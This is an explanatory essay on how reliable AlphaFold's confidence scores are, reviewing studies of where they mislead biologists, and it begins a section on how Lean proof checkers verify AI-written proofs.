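AlphaFold gives its users more information for judging its predictions than KataGo, whose estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% in games it was about to lose to the ring attack. For a protein with 300 building blocks, AlphaFold outputs 300 confidence scores, one for each block, and an error estimate for every pair. Researchers have compared the scores with thousands of structures from laboratory experiments. On average the scores are about right, and low scores usually mark the less accurate parts of a prediction. But about one in ten building blocks with top scores is still clearly misplaced.

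### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues. Every residue has backbone atoms, which link it to the next one, and a side chain that depends on the type of amino acid. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do.

AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together in evolution. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences.

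In 2020 AlphaFold's developers entered AlphaFold 2 in a blind test, in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. AlphaFold 2 produced the more than 200 million predictions in the public AlphaFold database, and most studies of the confidence scores are about this version.

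A biologist can't tell by looking whether a predicted fold is right, because many wrong folds are physically possible and AlphaFold has learned what proteins normally look like. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) examined predictions for 102 proteins with known structures. On average, 98% of the predicted residues had normal backbone angles, compared with 97% in the experimental structures. Only 0.2% of the predicted side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the experimental ones. The predictions looked slightly better than the experimental structures on both measures, although many parts of the predictions were wrong.

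### lDDT: scoring a prediction against the truth

The local distance difference test, or lDDT, measures how well a predicted structure matches a known one. AlphaFold uses a version that considers only one backbone atom per residue, the alpha carbon. *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* explains the calculation for a single residue:

1. Find all the other alpha carbons within 15 Å of this residue's alpha carbon in the true structure.
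2. Measure the distance to each of them in the true structure and in the prediction, and note the difference.
3. Work out what share of these distances the prediction reproduces to within 0.5 Å, then to within 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Average the four shares. Users usually see the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a residue has four such neighbours, and the predicted distances to them are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å. One error is under 0.5 Å, two are under 1 Å, and three are under both 2 Å and 4 Å. The residue's lDDT is the average of these shares (25%, 50%, 75% and 75%), or about 56.

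The calculation never lays one structure on top of the other, so a mistake in one part of the protein doesn't lower the scores of distant parts that are correct.

### pLDDT: predicting the score

Calculating a prediction's lDDT requires knowing the protein's actual structure. When that structure is unknown, AlphaFold can only estimate the score, and this estimate is called the predicted lDDT, or pLDDT.

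A small network at the end of AlphaFold makes this estimate. Its input is 384 numbers that the main network computes for each residue, according to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*. The true structures used in training are known from experiments, so the training program can calculate each predicted residue's actual lDDT and adjust the small network to bring its estimates closer to that value. The small network learns which patterns in its input go with good or bad predictions.

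Unlike KataGo's win rates, which come from self-play, AlphaFold's confidence scores come from comparisons with laboratory results, which don't share the program's blind spots.

Five versions of the network each predict the structure, and AlphaFold uses the confidence scores to select the best prediction.

A pLDDT of 90 does not mean that a residue has a 90% chance of being correct. It means that AlphaFold expects the residue's lDDT to be about 90. The database sorts the scores into four coloured bands:

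| pLDDT | Label | Colour | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Dark blue | Backbone accurate, and about 80% of side chains point the right way |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | Light blue | Backbone generally correct |
| 50 to 70 | Low | Yellow | Use with caution |
| Below 50 | Very low | Orange | Often no fixed shape |

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) gave the interpretations of the two upper bands in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. The colours hide differences within a band, since residues scoring 71 and 89 are both light blue. ChimeraX, a program for viewing structures, blends its colours gradually instead (UCSF RBVI, *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring*).

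### PAE: are the parts in the right place?

Many proteins consist of several domains, parts of the chain that fold independently. pLDDT can show that each domain has the right shape, but it reveals little about how the domains fit together. For that, AlphaFold provides the predicted aligned error, or PAE. *PAE*, a guide from EMBL-EBI, which hosts the database, defines it for pairs of residues. It is the expected distance between the predicted and true positions of residue X if the two structures were aligned at residue Y.

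Consider an invented protein with two domains, A and B, of 150 residues each. Every residue has a pLDDT above 90, and the average PAE values are as follows:

| | Expected error in A | Expected error in B |
|---|---|---|
| Structures matched at a residue in A | 2 Å | 25 Å |
| Structures matched at a residue in B | 25 Å | 2 Å |

AlphaFold's confidence is high for the shapes of domains A and B but low for B's position relative to A. The picture still shows B in one definite place because the program has to output coordinates for every atom.

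Suppose the centre of B is 40 Å from the point where the domains join, and that B in the real protein is rotated about this point by 60 degrees relative to the prediction. The centre of B is then 2 × 40 × sin 30° = 40 Å from its predicted position. This barely affects the lDDT of most residues, because nearly all their neighbours within 15 Å belong to the same domain. All 300 confidence scores can therefore be accurate even though half the protein is in the wrong place.

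A biologist could use this prediction to study a pocket inside domain A, but should ignore any groove that appears between A and B. In a real example from EMBL-EBI, the human protein MDC1, two domains appear close together in the picture, but the PAE shows that their relative placement is essentially random.

AlphaFold can also combine its pairwise error estimates into a single score, called pTM, for the whole chain. In tests on 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between pTM and the accuracy it is meant to predict.

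### Is pLDDT calibrated?

Jumper and colleagues used the same chains, whose structures all came out after AlphaFold's training data ended, to test pLDDT. The line that best fitted the results was:

actual lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

AlphaFold's confidence scores are very well calibrated on average. Chains with a pLDDT of 90 had an average actual lDDT of about 88.6, and chains with a pLDDT of 70 had an average of about 68.6. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a similar relationship across 2.76 million individual residues, where a pLDDT of 90 corresponds to an lDDT of 88.9.

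The scores are less reliable for any single residue. The correlation between pLDDT and lDDT was 0.73 for individual residues, so pLDDT accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy.

DeepMind ran both tests, which measured lDDT, but a biologist usually wants to know how far an atom is from its true position. Terwilliger and colleagues measured this distance by laying predictions over experimental structures and comparing the positions of the alpha carbons. As a baseline, they did the same with pairs of experimental structures of the same protein from crystals with different packing.

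| | Median error or difference | Share over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors become larger and more common as the score falls, so the score helps users find the weak parts. But many large errors occur in residues with high scores. About 86% of the residues in this sample scored above 90. If 10% of those were off by more than 2 Å, they made up roughly two-thirds of all errors that large, and a biologist who distrusted only the yellow and orange parts would have missed most of them.

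The figures for the lower bands are less certain, because only about 4% of the residues scored below 80. The sample was also unusually easy for AlphaFold. In its predictions for all human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90.

How much these errors matter depends on how the predicted structure is used. The structures of distantly related proteins often differ by 2 or 3 Å, so a typical error of 1.1 Å hardly affects a comparison between them. The same error can ruin an analysis of how a drug molecule fits into a protein.

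### Checking predictions against crystal data

Experimenters also make mistakes, and some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold might be right where it disagrees with a published structure.

Most experimental structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers shine X-rays through a crystal made of many copies of a protein, use the resulting pattern to calculate a map of where its electrons are, and build a model of the atoms that fits the map. Terwilliger and colleagues tested the objection by calculating new maps for 102 crystals without using the published models. They did use AlphaFold predictions in the process, and any bias this introduced would favour AlphaFold.

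The published models fitted the new maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. Some predictions were gently distorted over long distances. Bending them smoothly towards the published models raised their correlation to 0.67, so most of the gap came from other errors.

About 20% of the side chains with a pLDDT of at least 70 had a clearly different shape from the published model, and 7% of all the side chains tested were incompatible with the map. Between two crystals of the same protein, these figures were 6% and 2%. The errors also affected residues that biologists care about. Of the 733 that the original papers mentioned by name, 53 (also 7%) were incompatible with the map.

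Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions* says the study found that even the most confident predictions have about twice the error of experimental structures. That fairly summarizes the difference between 0.6 Å and 0.3 Å, but the 0.3 Å isn't purely experimental error, because a protein can take a slightly different shape in a different crystal.

Shao, Bittrich and colleagues, in *Assessing PDB Macromolecular Crystal Structure Confidence*, tested whether pLDDT is high for the same residues that experiments determine well. In more than 41,000 crystal structures of human proteins, they compared each residue's pLDDT with how well the experimental model of that residue fitted the electron density map. The median correlation across structures was about 0.41, with a range from −0.48 to 0.95.

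This is weaker evidence against pLDDT than it may seem. Residues that are clearly visible in crystals nearly all have high scores, with a median of about 96, so there is little variation to correlate with anything. A poor fit can also result from problems with the experiment. One structure of a tumour-associated protein had a poor fit despite a median pLDDT of 94, probably because of a lack of X-ray data. The predicted and experimental backbones agreed to within about 0.5 Å outside one loop.

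Shao and colleagues also show why a high pLDDT is weaker evidence about side chains than about the backbone. AlphaFold's prediction for one of the two types of chain in human haemoglobin has a median score of 98.6. The predicted backbone was within 0.3 to 0.5 Å of three very precise crystal structures, but the error over all atoms except hydrogen was 0.7 to 1.5 Å. AlphaFold learns pLDDT from alpha carbons alone, so a misplaced side chain doesn't directly lower the score. They recommend using a good experimental structure, whenever one exists, instead of a prediction.

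### Letting the data correct the prediction

Crystallographers can use AlphaFold without deciding by eye which parts of a prediction to trust. They need a rough model to start from because an X-ray detector records only the strength of the scattered waves. A map of the molecule also requires their phases, which describe how the waves line up with one another. In molecular replacement, researchers use a computer to place a similar structure in the crystal and estimate the missing phases from it. The starting model usually has to be within 1 to 2 Å of the truth over about half the structure.

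AlphaFold's predictions are often good enough for this. Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, automated the procedure:

1. Predict the structure from the sequence.
2. Remove residues with a pLDDT below 70, and convert the other scores into estimates of how uncertain each atom's position is.
3. Split the prediction into compact domains, so that an error in their relative placement does no harm. Terwilliger (2024), in *Using AlphaFold predictions for structure determination*, describes using PAE for this.
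4. Find the positions in the crystal where these pieces best explain the X-ray data.
5. Calculate a map, and rebuild the model to fit it.
6. Give the rebuilt model to AlphaFold as a template, predict the structure again, and repeat.

They tested the procedure on 215 structures that experimenters had solved with a different technique, typically used when molecular replacement is likely to fail. It succeeded in 187 cases, or 87%. In the successful cases, an average of 90% of the predicted residues had a pLDDT of at least 70, compared with 50% in the failures. The scores are therefore a good guide to whether the method will work.

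In one case, the first prediction was off by 2.9 Å overall, and much of one domain was in the wrong place. After one round of rebuilding, the rebuilt model matched the published structure to within 0.1 Å, although about a tenth of the residues were still missing or misplaced. Using this model as a template, AlphaFold produced a new prediction that was off by 0.5 Å and placed 99% of residues within 2 Å. Three rounds took about seven hours.

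Crystallographers can also tell when the procedure has failed. They set aside part of the X-ray data, fit the model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the set-aside part. The mismatch, called the free R value, had a median of 0.30 in the successful cases, while most failures had a value above 0.5 or another clear warning sign. A crystallographer who trusts a bad prediction therefore usually loses a few hours, but a biologist without experimental data may build months of work on it.

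### Low-scoring regions that are still useful

Low scores have several causes. Many proteins contain stretches with no fixed shape, and pLDDT detects these about as well as the best specialised programs did in 2021. A low score there correctly indicates that there is no single structure to predict. In other cases, AlphaFold has failed to predict a structure that does exist. Shao and colleagues mention human insulin, where AlphaFold's prediction looks nothing like the very high-resolution crystal structure and some of the mismatched residues score below 50.

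Sometimes, however, AlphaFold gives a low score to a prediction that is nearly right. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) divides regions scoring below 70 into three main types:

- "Barbed wire" consists of wide loops that touch nothing else and have many impossible bond angles. Its coordinates are meaningless.
- "Pseudostructure" looks a little like the spirals and strands of normal proteins, but lacks most of the bonds that would hold them together. It usually has no predictive value either.
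- "Near-predictive" regions are packed together like a real protein and have normal geometry. Some are close to the true structure.

The score alone can't separate these types. Barbed wire mostly scores below 50 and near-predictive regions tend to score higher, but pseudostructure occurs at every score from 20 to 70. The researchers therefore wrote a program that also checks how tightly the residues are packed and whether their geometry is plausible.

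The paper found 551 human proteins with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues. Only 35 had an experimental structure covering much of the low-scoring part. The best matches included parts of a large complex that helps cells start making proteins. One of these parts had very low scores, yet its prediction closely matched the experimental structure. The paper also cites 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which residues with scores as low as 40 helped with molecular replacement.

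These examples show that a cut-off at 70 discards some good predictions, but not how often near-predictive regions are correct. Crystallographers can try including these regions and see whether the fit to their data improves. A biologist without such data should treat the regions as guesses.

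## AlphaFold: where high confidence misleads and how biologists found out

AlphaFold's pLDDT score estimates how well a prediction would match an experimental structure of the same protein. Biologists often want to know something else, such as whether the protein has a second shape, what a mutation does to it, or whether a drug binds to it. A score that is well calibrated for the match to one structure can be a poor guide to these questions. Researchers learned this mostly by testing AlphaFold on cases where they already knew, or could work out, what should happen.

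### Proteins that switch between two folds

Some proteins have two different folds and often switch between them when they bind another molecule. AlphaFold may predict one fold accurately, with a justifiably high pLDDT, without showing the user that the other exists.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested 92 proteins for which experiments had revealed both folds. They used AlphaFold 3, several versions of AlphaFold 2, and two methods meant to produce alternative shapes by altering the set of related sequences AlphaFold receives. More than 280,000 predictions captured both folds for only 32 of the proteins, or 35%. AlphaFold 3 alone captured both folds for seven, even though the researchers included as many binding partners as they could.

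Most of these structures were probably in the training data. Experimenters confirmed seven fold-switching proteins only after training had ended. About 280,000 further predictions for those seven captured the alternative fold of just one.

In this test, using confidence scores to pick out the real folds from many predictions made the results worse. With the most successful method, about 30% of all predictions matched neither fold, compared with nearly 70% of the highest-ranked ones. AlphaFold 2 also did no better than chance at predicting the more stable fold more accurately and confidently than the other.

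Chakravarty and colleagues chose proteins known to switch folds, so their results don't show how often an ordinary prediction misses a second fold. Newer programs still have this problem. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, concludes that deep-learning models still tend to predict one dominant shape and often miss the alternatives. The December 2024 round of CASP, the blind test that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, included ten targets with several states, and *The Disordome Paradigm* cites the results as further evidence of this weakness.

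### Mutations that change the shape

Most single mutations barely change a protein's shape, so a program that ignored mutations and always returned the normal structure would usually be about right. It would fail on the mutations that do change the shape, which matter most.

Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, compared crystal structures of 6,967 mutants with those of the normal versions of the same proteins. Because structures of the same protein usually differ between crystals, they used only proteins with at least five structures of the normal version and measured each mutation's effect relative to those differences. At the mutated residue, the average change was about twice the usual difference.

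Across all the mutants, AlphaFold 3's predicted changes had a correlation of about 0.55 with the real ones. For the most disruptive mutations, the correlation fell to about 0.2. Considering only predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90 did not help. Boltz-2, a newer open-source program that builds on AlphaFold 3's design, gave similar results.

The high pLDDT may still be accurate in many of these cases. A mutation's effect is usually concentrated within a few ångströms of the mutated residue, and it may be no larger than the errors in a good prediction. AlphaFold also learned to reproduce one structure for each sequence and did not train on the differences between a protein and its mutants.

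Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins. They chose damaging replacements, such as a large amino acid that attracts water in place of a small one that repels it. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. Its overall confidence score averaged 0.73 with 5% replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced. Users commonly treat any score above 0.6 as high confidence.

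These comparisons are with AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the original protein, because nobody made the mutants in a laboratory. Some mutants might keep their fold, but it is hard to believe that most would after so much deliberate damage. The predictions from ESMFold, a program that doesn't use related sequences, changed much more. Feldman and colleagues leave open whether the changed predictions were correct.

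### Disordered regions that look folded

AlphaFold 2 usually draws a region with no fixed shape as "barbed wire", which biologists soon learn to recognise. AlphaFold 3 builds a structure by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, which can make a disordered region look properly folded. According to a review titled *AlphaFold 3*, such regions usually still have a confidence score (pLDDT) well below 50. A user who colours the structure by pLDDT will therefore normally notice that the folded appearance is misleading.

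AlphaFold 2 sometimes invents order too. In proteins with experimentally confirmed disorder, *Fold or flop* found that it often draws long helices.

Disordered regions with high scores are harder to detect. Some regions fold only when they bind a partner or when conditions in the cell change, and *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* notes that these can have a high pLDDT. The predicted structure can then be correct for the bound protein but wrong for the same protein on its own.

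*Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) compared AlphaFold 3's confidence scores (pLDDT) with experimental records for 72 mostly disordered proteins. The paper counted a residue as ordered if its score was above 70. The scores disagreed with the records for 32% of residues. About a third of these disagreements, or 10% of all residues, were in regions that can fold under some conditions. AlphaFold 3 also gave high scores to 82% of the residues in a plant-type stress protein that is entirely disordered on its own.

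The paper calls the other 22% "hallucinations", but that figure also includes ordered residues that received low scores, so the rate of false order is lower. The sample is small, and a single cut-off at 70 is a crude test. Changing the random starting point made almost no difference to the scores, which is still useful to know for anyone who reruns a prediction as a check.

### ipTM and the problem of long tails

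Biologists also use AlphaFold to predict which proteins bind to each other. They give it two sequences and look at a score called ipTM, which runs from 0 to 1. According to *A deep learning method for predicting interactions for intrinsically disordered regions*, a value above 0.75 counts as highly confident and one below 0.6 as a likely failure.

Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, explains how AlphaFold calculates ipTM and why it can mislead. The calculation uses the same aligned errors as PAE, and for two chains it works approximately like this:

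1. Choose a residue in one chain and align the predicted and true structures there.
2. For every residue in the other chain, convert the expected error into a score, 1 / (1 + (PAE / d₀)²).
3. Average these scores over the whole of the other chain.
4. Repeat this for every residue in both chains, and keep the highest average.

The constant d₀ sets how large an error the score tolerates. It grows with the number of residues L in the two chains together:

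d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

For 500 residues, d₀ is about 8 Å. An expected error of 2 Å then scores 0.94, and one of 25 Å scores 0.09.

The problem comes from averaging confidence over a whole chain. Many proteins have long disordered tails that take no part in the binding, and every residue in a tail lowers the average because AlphaFold can't predict where the tail will be relative to the other protein.

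Dunbrack demonstrates this with KRAS and the part of RAF1 that binds to it. With only the folded parts of both proteins, ipTM is 0.9. Adding a disordered tail to RAF1 leaves it at 0.9, because AlphaFold can align at a residue in RAF1 and average over KRAS, which has no tail. But when 120 disordered residues are added to each protein, every average includes a tail. KRAS is now 41% disordered, so the best average is roughly 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.61. AlphaFold outputs 0.59, just below the level that users take as a sign of failure, although the two proteins still fit together in the same way.

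Before Dunbrack explained the problem, users had noticed that ipTM went up when they cut off a protein's disordered tails and ran AlphaFold again, even though the predicted contacts stayed the same. A chess engine is inconsistent in the same way if it gives different scores to mirror-image positions. Tests of ipTM had mostly missed the problem because they used sequences from the database of solved structures, which usually come from pieces of protein with few disordered parts.

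Trimming the sequences is not a good general solution, because the user has to know which parts bind and AlphaFold seems to make better predictions when it has the surrounding sequence. *actifpTM* notes this second problem and proposes another corrected score.

### How ipSAE repairs the score

Dunbrack's replacement, ipSAE, averages only over residues whose PAE is below a cut-off, usually 10 or 15 Å, which excludes the tails. It also calculates d₀ from the number of residues that pass the cut-off instead of the full length of both chains.

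The second change prevents false alarms. RAF1 and RIPK1 are not known to bind, and their ipTM is a low 0.29. Applying the cut-off alone raises the score to 0.46, because it keeps whichever residues have the smallest errors. But only 75 residues pass the cut-off, so the second change lowers d₀ from 11.75 to 3.05 Å. An expected error of 12 Å then scores 0.06 instead of 0.49, and the final ipSAE is 0.04.

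The table shows some of Dunbrack's examples. All use full-length proteins except the last, which uses only one domain of RAF1.

| Pair | Is the prediction right? | ipTM | actifpTM | ipSAE (10 Å cut-off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDM2 and p53 | Yes, within 1.3 Å | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| KEAP1 and NRF2 | Yes, within 1.2 Å | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| MAPK10 and SH3BP5 | No, the wrong segment binds | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
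| RAF1 and lysozyme | Presumably they don't bind | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The correct prediction for MDM2 and p53 has the lowest ipTM of the four. A biologist who ranked these pairs by ipTM would have put a wrong prediction and a probable non-binder above it.

Dunbrack also compared 40 real protein pairs, whose structures came out after AlphaFold's training cutoff, with 70 random pairings of the same proteins. The ipTM values of real and random pairs overlapped between 0.3 and 0.7, and ipSAE separated the two groups better. The test is small, and Dunbrack says more work is needed to show whether ipSAE can also rank different predictions of the same pair by accuracy. The ipSAE formula is also somewhat arbitrary for very short chains.

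ipSAE can be calculated from AlphaFold's ordinary output files, so Dunbrack could publish it as a short program without retraining anything. Biologists have started using it. The 2026 screen *AlphaFold‐driven discovery of oxysterol‐binding protein‐related protein‐phosphoinositide 3‐, 4‐, and 5‐phosphatase interactions* reports ipSAE alongside ipTM. Fixing ipTM was much easier than fixing KataGo because AlphaFold's PAE values already contained the information users needed, and ipTM only summarized it poorly.

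### Drug molecules in pockets that no longer fit

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, called co-folding models, can predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule that binds to it. On a standard test in which the user specifies the binding site, AlphaFold 3 places over 93% of molecules within 2 Å of their true position. AutoDock Vina, a traditional physics-based program, places about 60% within that distance.

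Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether co-folding models make their predictions by learning how atoms attract and repel each other. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged residues help hold it in the protein's binding pocket. The researchers replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways, and used detailed physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would still bind.

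| Residues in the pocket | Effect of the change | ATP bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61% |
| All glycine | Removes the side chains that hold ATP | 42% |
| All phenylalanine | Fills the pocket with bulky, water-repelling groups | 0% |
| Opposites in size and polarity | Disrupts both the shape and the chemistry | 0% |

They ran the altered proteins through AlphaFold 3 and three other models. With glycine substituted, all four left ATP where it was. With phenylalanine, two models kept ATP entirely inside the filled pocket, and the other two moved it but still tended to place it at the same site. With the opposite residues, the models put ATP in its usual place. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

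CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the researchers repeated the test on MEK1 and a drug-like molecule that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four models again barely moved the molecule, and the fourth had placed it wrongly even in the original protein. They then altered the pockets in 285 other complexes, and AlphaFold 3 still left more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly where they were. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, it put the molecule in its original position 42% to 52% of the time, depending on the alteration, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

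The glycine results are the weakest evidence against the models. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone in that pocket, and the simulations suggest it often binds, so some of those predictions may be right.

The journal's *Peer Review File* contains several other objections. One reviewer pointed out that the models were trained on molecules that do bind, so their failure to recognise ones that don't is unsurprising. That seems right to me, and it is also a good reason not to use their confidence as evidence of binding, because a model that assumes the molecule binds can only estimate where it would sit.

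Another reviewer noted that in the original case studies, pLDDT was above 90 for the intact proteins and fell below 90 after the changes, so users did get a warning. Masters and colleagues replied that about 80% of the predictions for the 285 complexes were correct, but fewer than 5% of the complexes had an average score above 90 for the molecule. A cut-off at 90 would therefore have rejected nearly all the correct predictions.

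They also conceded that they had no laboratory evidence that the altered proteins fail to bind. Their simulations support this for only a few systems, and physical calculations that require less computing could not replace the simulations. In one of these calculations, ATP bound more strongly to the pocket full of phenylalanine than to the original pocket.

### Memory or physics?

The altered pockets suggest the models rely heavily on recognising a familiar protein. Changing 11 residues leaves most of the sequence intact, so a search for related proteins probably returns the same ones, with ATP in the same place. This can't be the whole explanation, because Masters and colleagues say Chai-1, one of the four models, had the same problem without using the results of such a search.

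Results from other tests differ on how much the models depend on memorization. Biozentrum's *AI models still reach limits in drug discovery* (2026) describes a test of four leading models on more than 2,600 complexes released after the models' training data ended. The models did well when the molecule and its way of binding resembled training examples, and much worse when the way of binding was new.

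*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result, based on 557 unpublished crystal structures of molecules bound to one coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 Å, compared with 41% for a traditional docking program. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a molecule resembled those in the training data.

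I think both results can be right. Kim and colleagues tested new molecules in a familiar pocket, since up to 326 of their earlier molecules for the same protein were public before training ended. AlphaFold 3 did badly when the protein changed shape, missing all 20 loop openings and finding only 4 of 19 backbone flips.

In that study, AlphaFold 3's confidence score was useful for judging positions. It was higher for a correct placement than for an incorrect one about 76% of the time. But in tests on three other proteins, the score was worse than traditional docking at separating molecules that bind from those that don't.

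Newer programs have improved some of this. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) explains that Boltz-2 applies simple physical rules while it builds a structure and also predicts how strongly a molecule binds, though AlphaFold 3 remains better at predicting structures. Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, reports that two other recent models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3, are still much less accurate on unfamiliar complexes. When Walters tried Boltz-2 on molecules that bind away from a protein's main pocket, it put most of them in the main pocket, typically 10 to 20 Å from where they belong.

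### Working rules and decisive experiments

Biologists usually start with the pLDDT cut-offs of 70 and 90. For pairs of proteins, many also apply the usual ipTM cut-offs, but some accept values down to 0.4 when the proteins have disordered regions. They then check PAE or ipSAE for a confidently predicted interface that the average obscures. For drug molecules, Masters and colleagues recommend checking for overlapping atoms, repeating the prediction with small changes, and running physical simulations before relying on the result.

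These checks decide which predictions are worth testing. As Terwilliger and colleagues argue, a prediction is a hypothesis, and the right experiment depends on what the biologist doubts:

| Doubt | Useful check on the computer | Experiment that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the protein have a second fold? | Look for different folds among known structures of close relatives | Determine the structure with and without the binding partner |
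| Does a mutation change the shape? | Look for existing structures of similar mutants | Determine the mutant's structure |
| Is a region really folded? | Check pLDDT and databases of known disorder | Observe the protein in solution, for example with nuclear magnetic resonance |
| Do two proteins bind? | Check PAE and ipSAE between the chains | Measure binding, then mutate a predicted contact and measure again |
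| Does a drug molecule bind in this position? | Look for similar complexes in the training data | Measure binding and determine the structure of the complex |

For drug molecules, both experiments are necessary, because a binding measurement can show that a molecule attaches to the protein even if it attaches in a different pocket from the one AlphaFold predicted.

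## Mathematics: how a proof checker removes the need to trust the prover

A mathematician who gets a proof from an AI system can often avoid having to work out how far to trust it, whereas a biologist has to make that judgment about a prediction from AlphaFold. If the proof is in a formal language, a separate program called a proof checker can test it. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it hardly matters how often the AI is wrong.

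Mathematicians cannot personally check every result they build on, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this problem, which predates AI, a "trust bottleneck". Reputation is little help in judging a proof that a language model wrote.

### Reading a formal proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those that ordinary proofs leave for a trained reader to fill in. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem, and each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. For example, if the list already contains A and "A implies B", the next statement may be B.

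Mathematicians write formal proofs in special languages, most often Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. This Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
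```

The first three lines are the statement, and the rest is the proof.

1. The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, a and b.
2. The second line assumes that both are even. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the assumption called ha is that there is a number k with a = 2 × k.
3. The third line is the claim that there is a number n with a + b = 2 × n. The words after it, ":= by", start the proof.
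4. The fourth line takes such a k from the first assumption and gives the equation a = 2 × k the name hk.
5. The fifth line does the same for b.
6. The last line proposes k + m as the number n. It replaces a with 2 × k and b with 2 × m, then uses a library rule for multiplying out brackets. Both sides of the equation are now identical, which completes the proof.

If someone changes k + m to k * m in the last line, Lean reports an error because the two sides no longer match.

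### The kernel

The last three lines are instructions, which Lean users call tactics. Lean runs them to build the full proof, then passes it to the kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects it. In Lean's logic, a proof is an object, and the statement specifies what kind of object it must be. For example, a proof that some n exists with a + b = 2 × n must be a pair containing a particular number and a proof that this number works. The kernel determines what kind of object it has received and compares that with the statement. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty object, the kernel rejects it.

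This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof system to output complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who started Automath, one of the first systems for checking proofs, in the late 1960s. Only the checker has to be correct, so the program that finds the proof can be arbitrarily large and unreliable. It may use a language model, blind search or guesswork.

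A small checker is also easier to inspect and to rewrite from scratch. *The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, describes running the site's 26 Lean files through six kernels, all of which accepted every file. Agreement between separately written kernels is useful because any one kernel can have a bug, as Lean's did in 2026.

Lean code can also compile with a gap in it. If a user writes "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean issues a warning and treats the unproved statement as an extra assumption. Users can find such gaps by having Lean list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Most ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard axioms.

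### Finding a proof and checking it

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with 20 plausible options at each. A program that tried every combination would have to go through 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible proofs. The checker only has to examine the 50 steps of the proof it receives.

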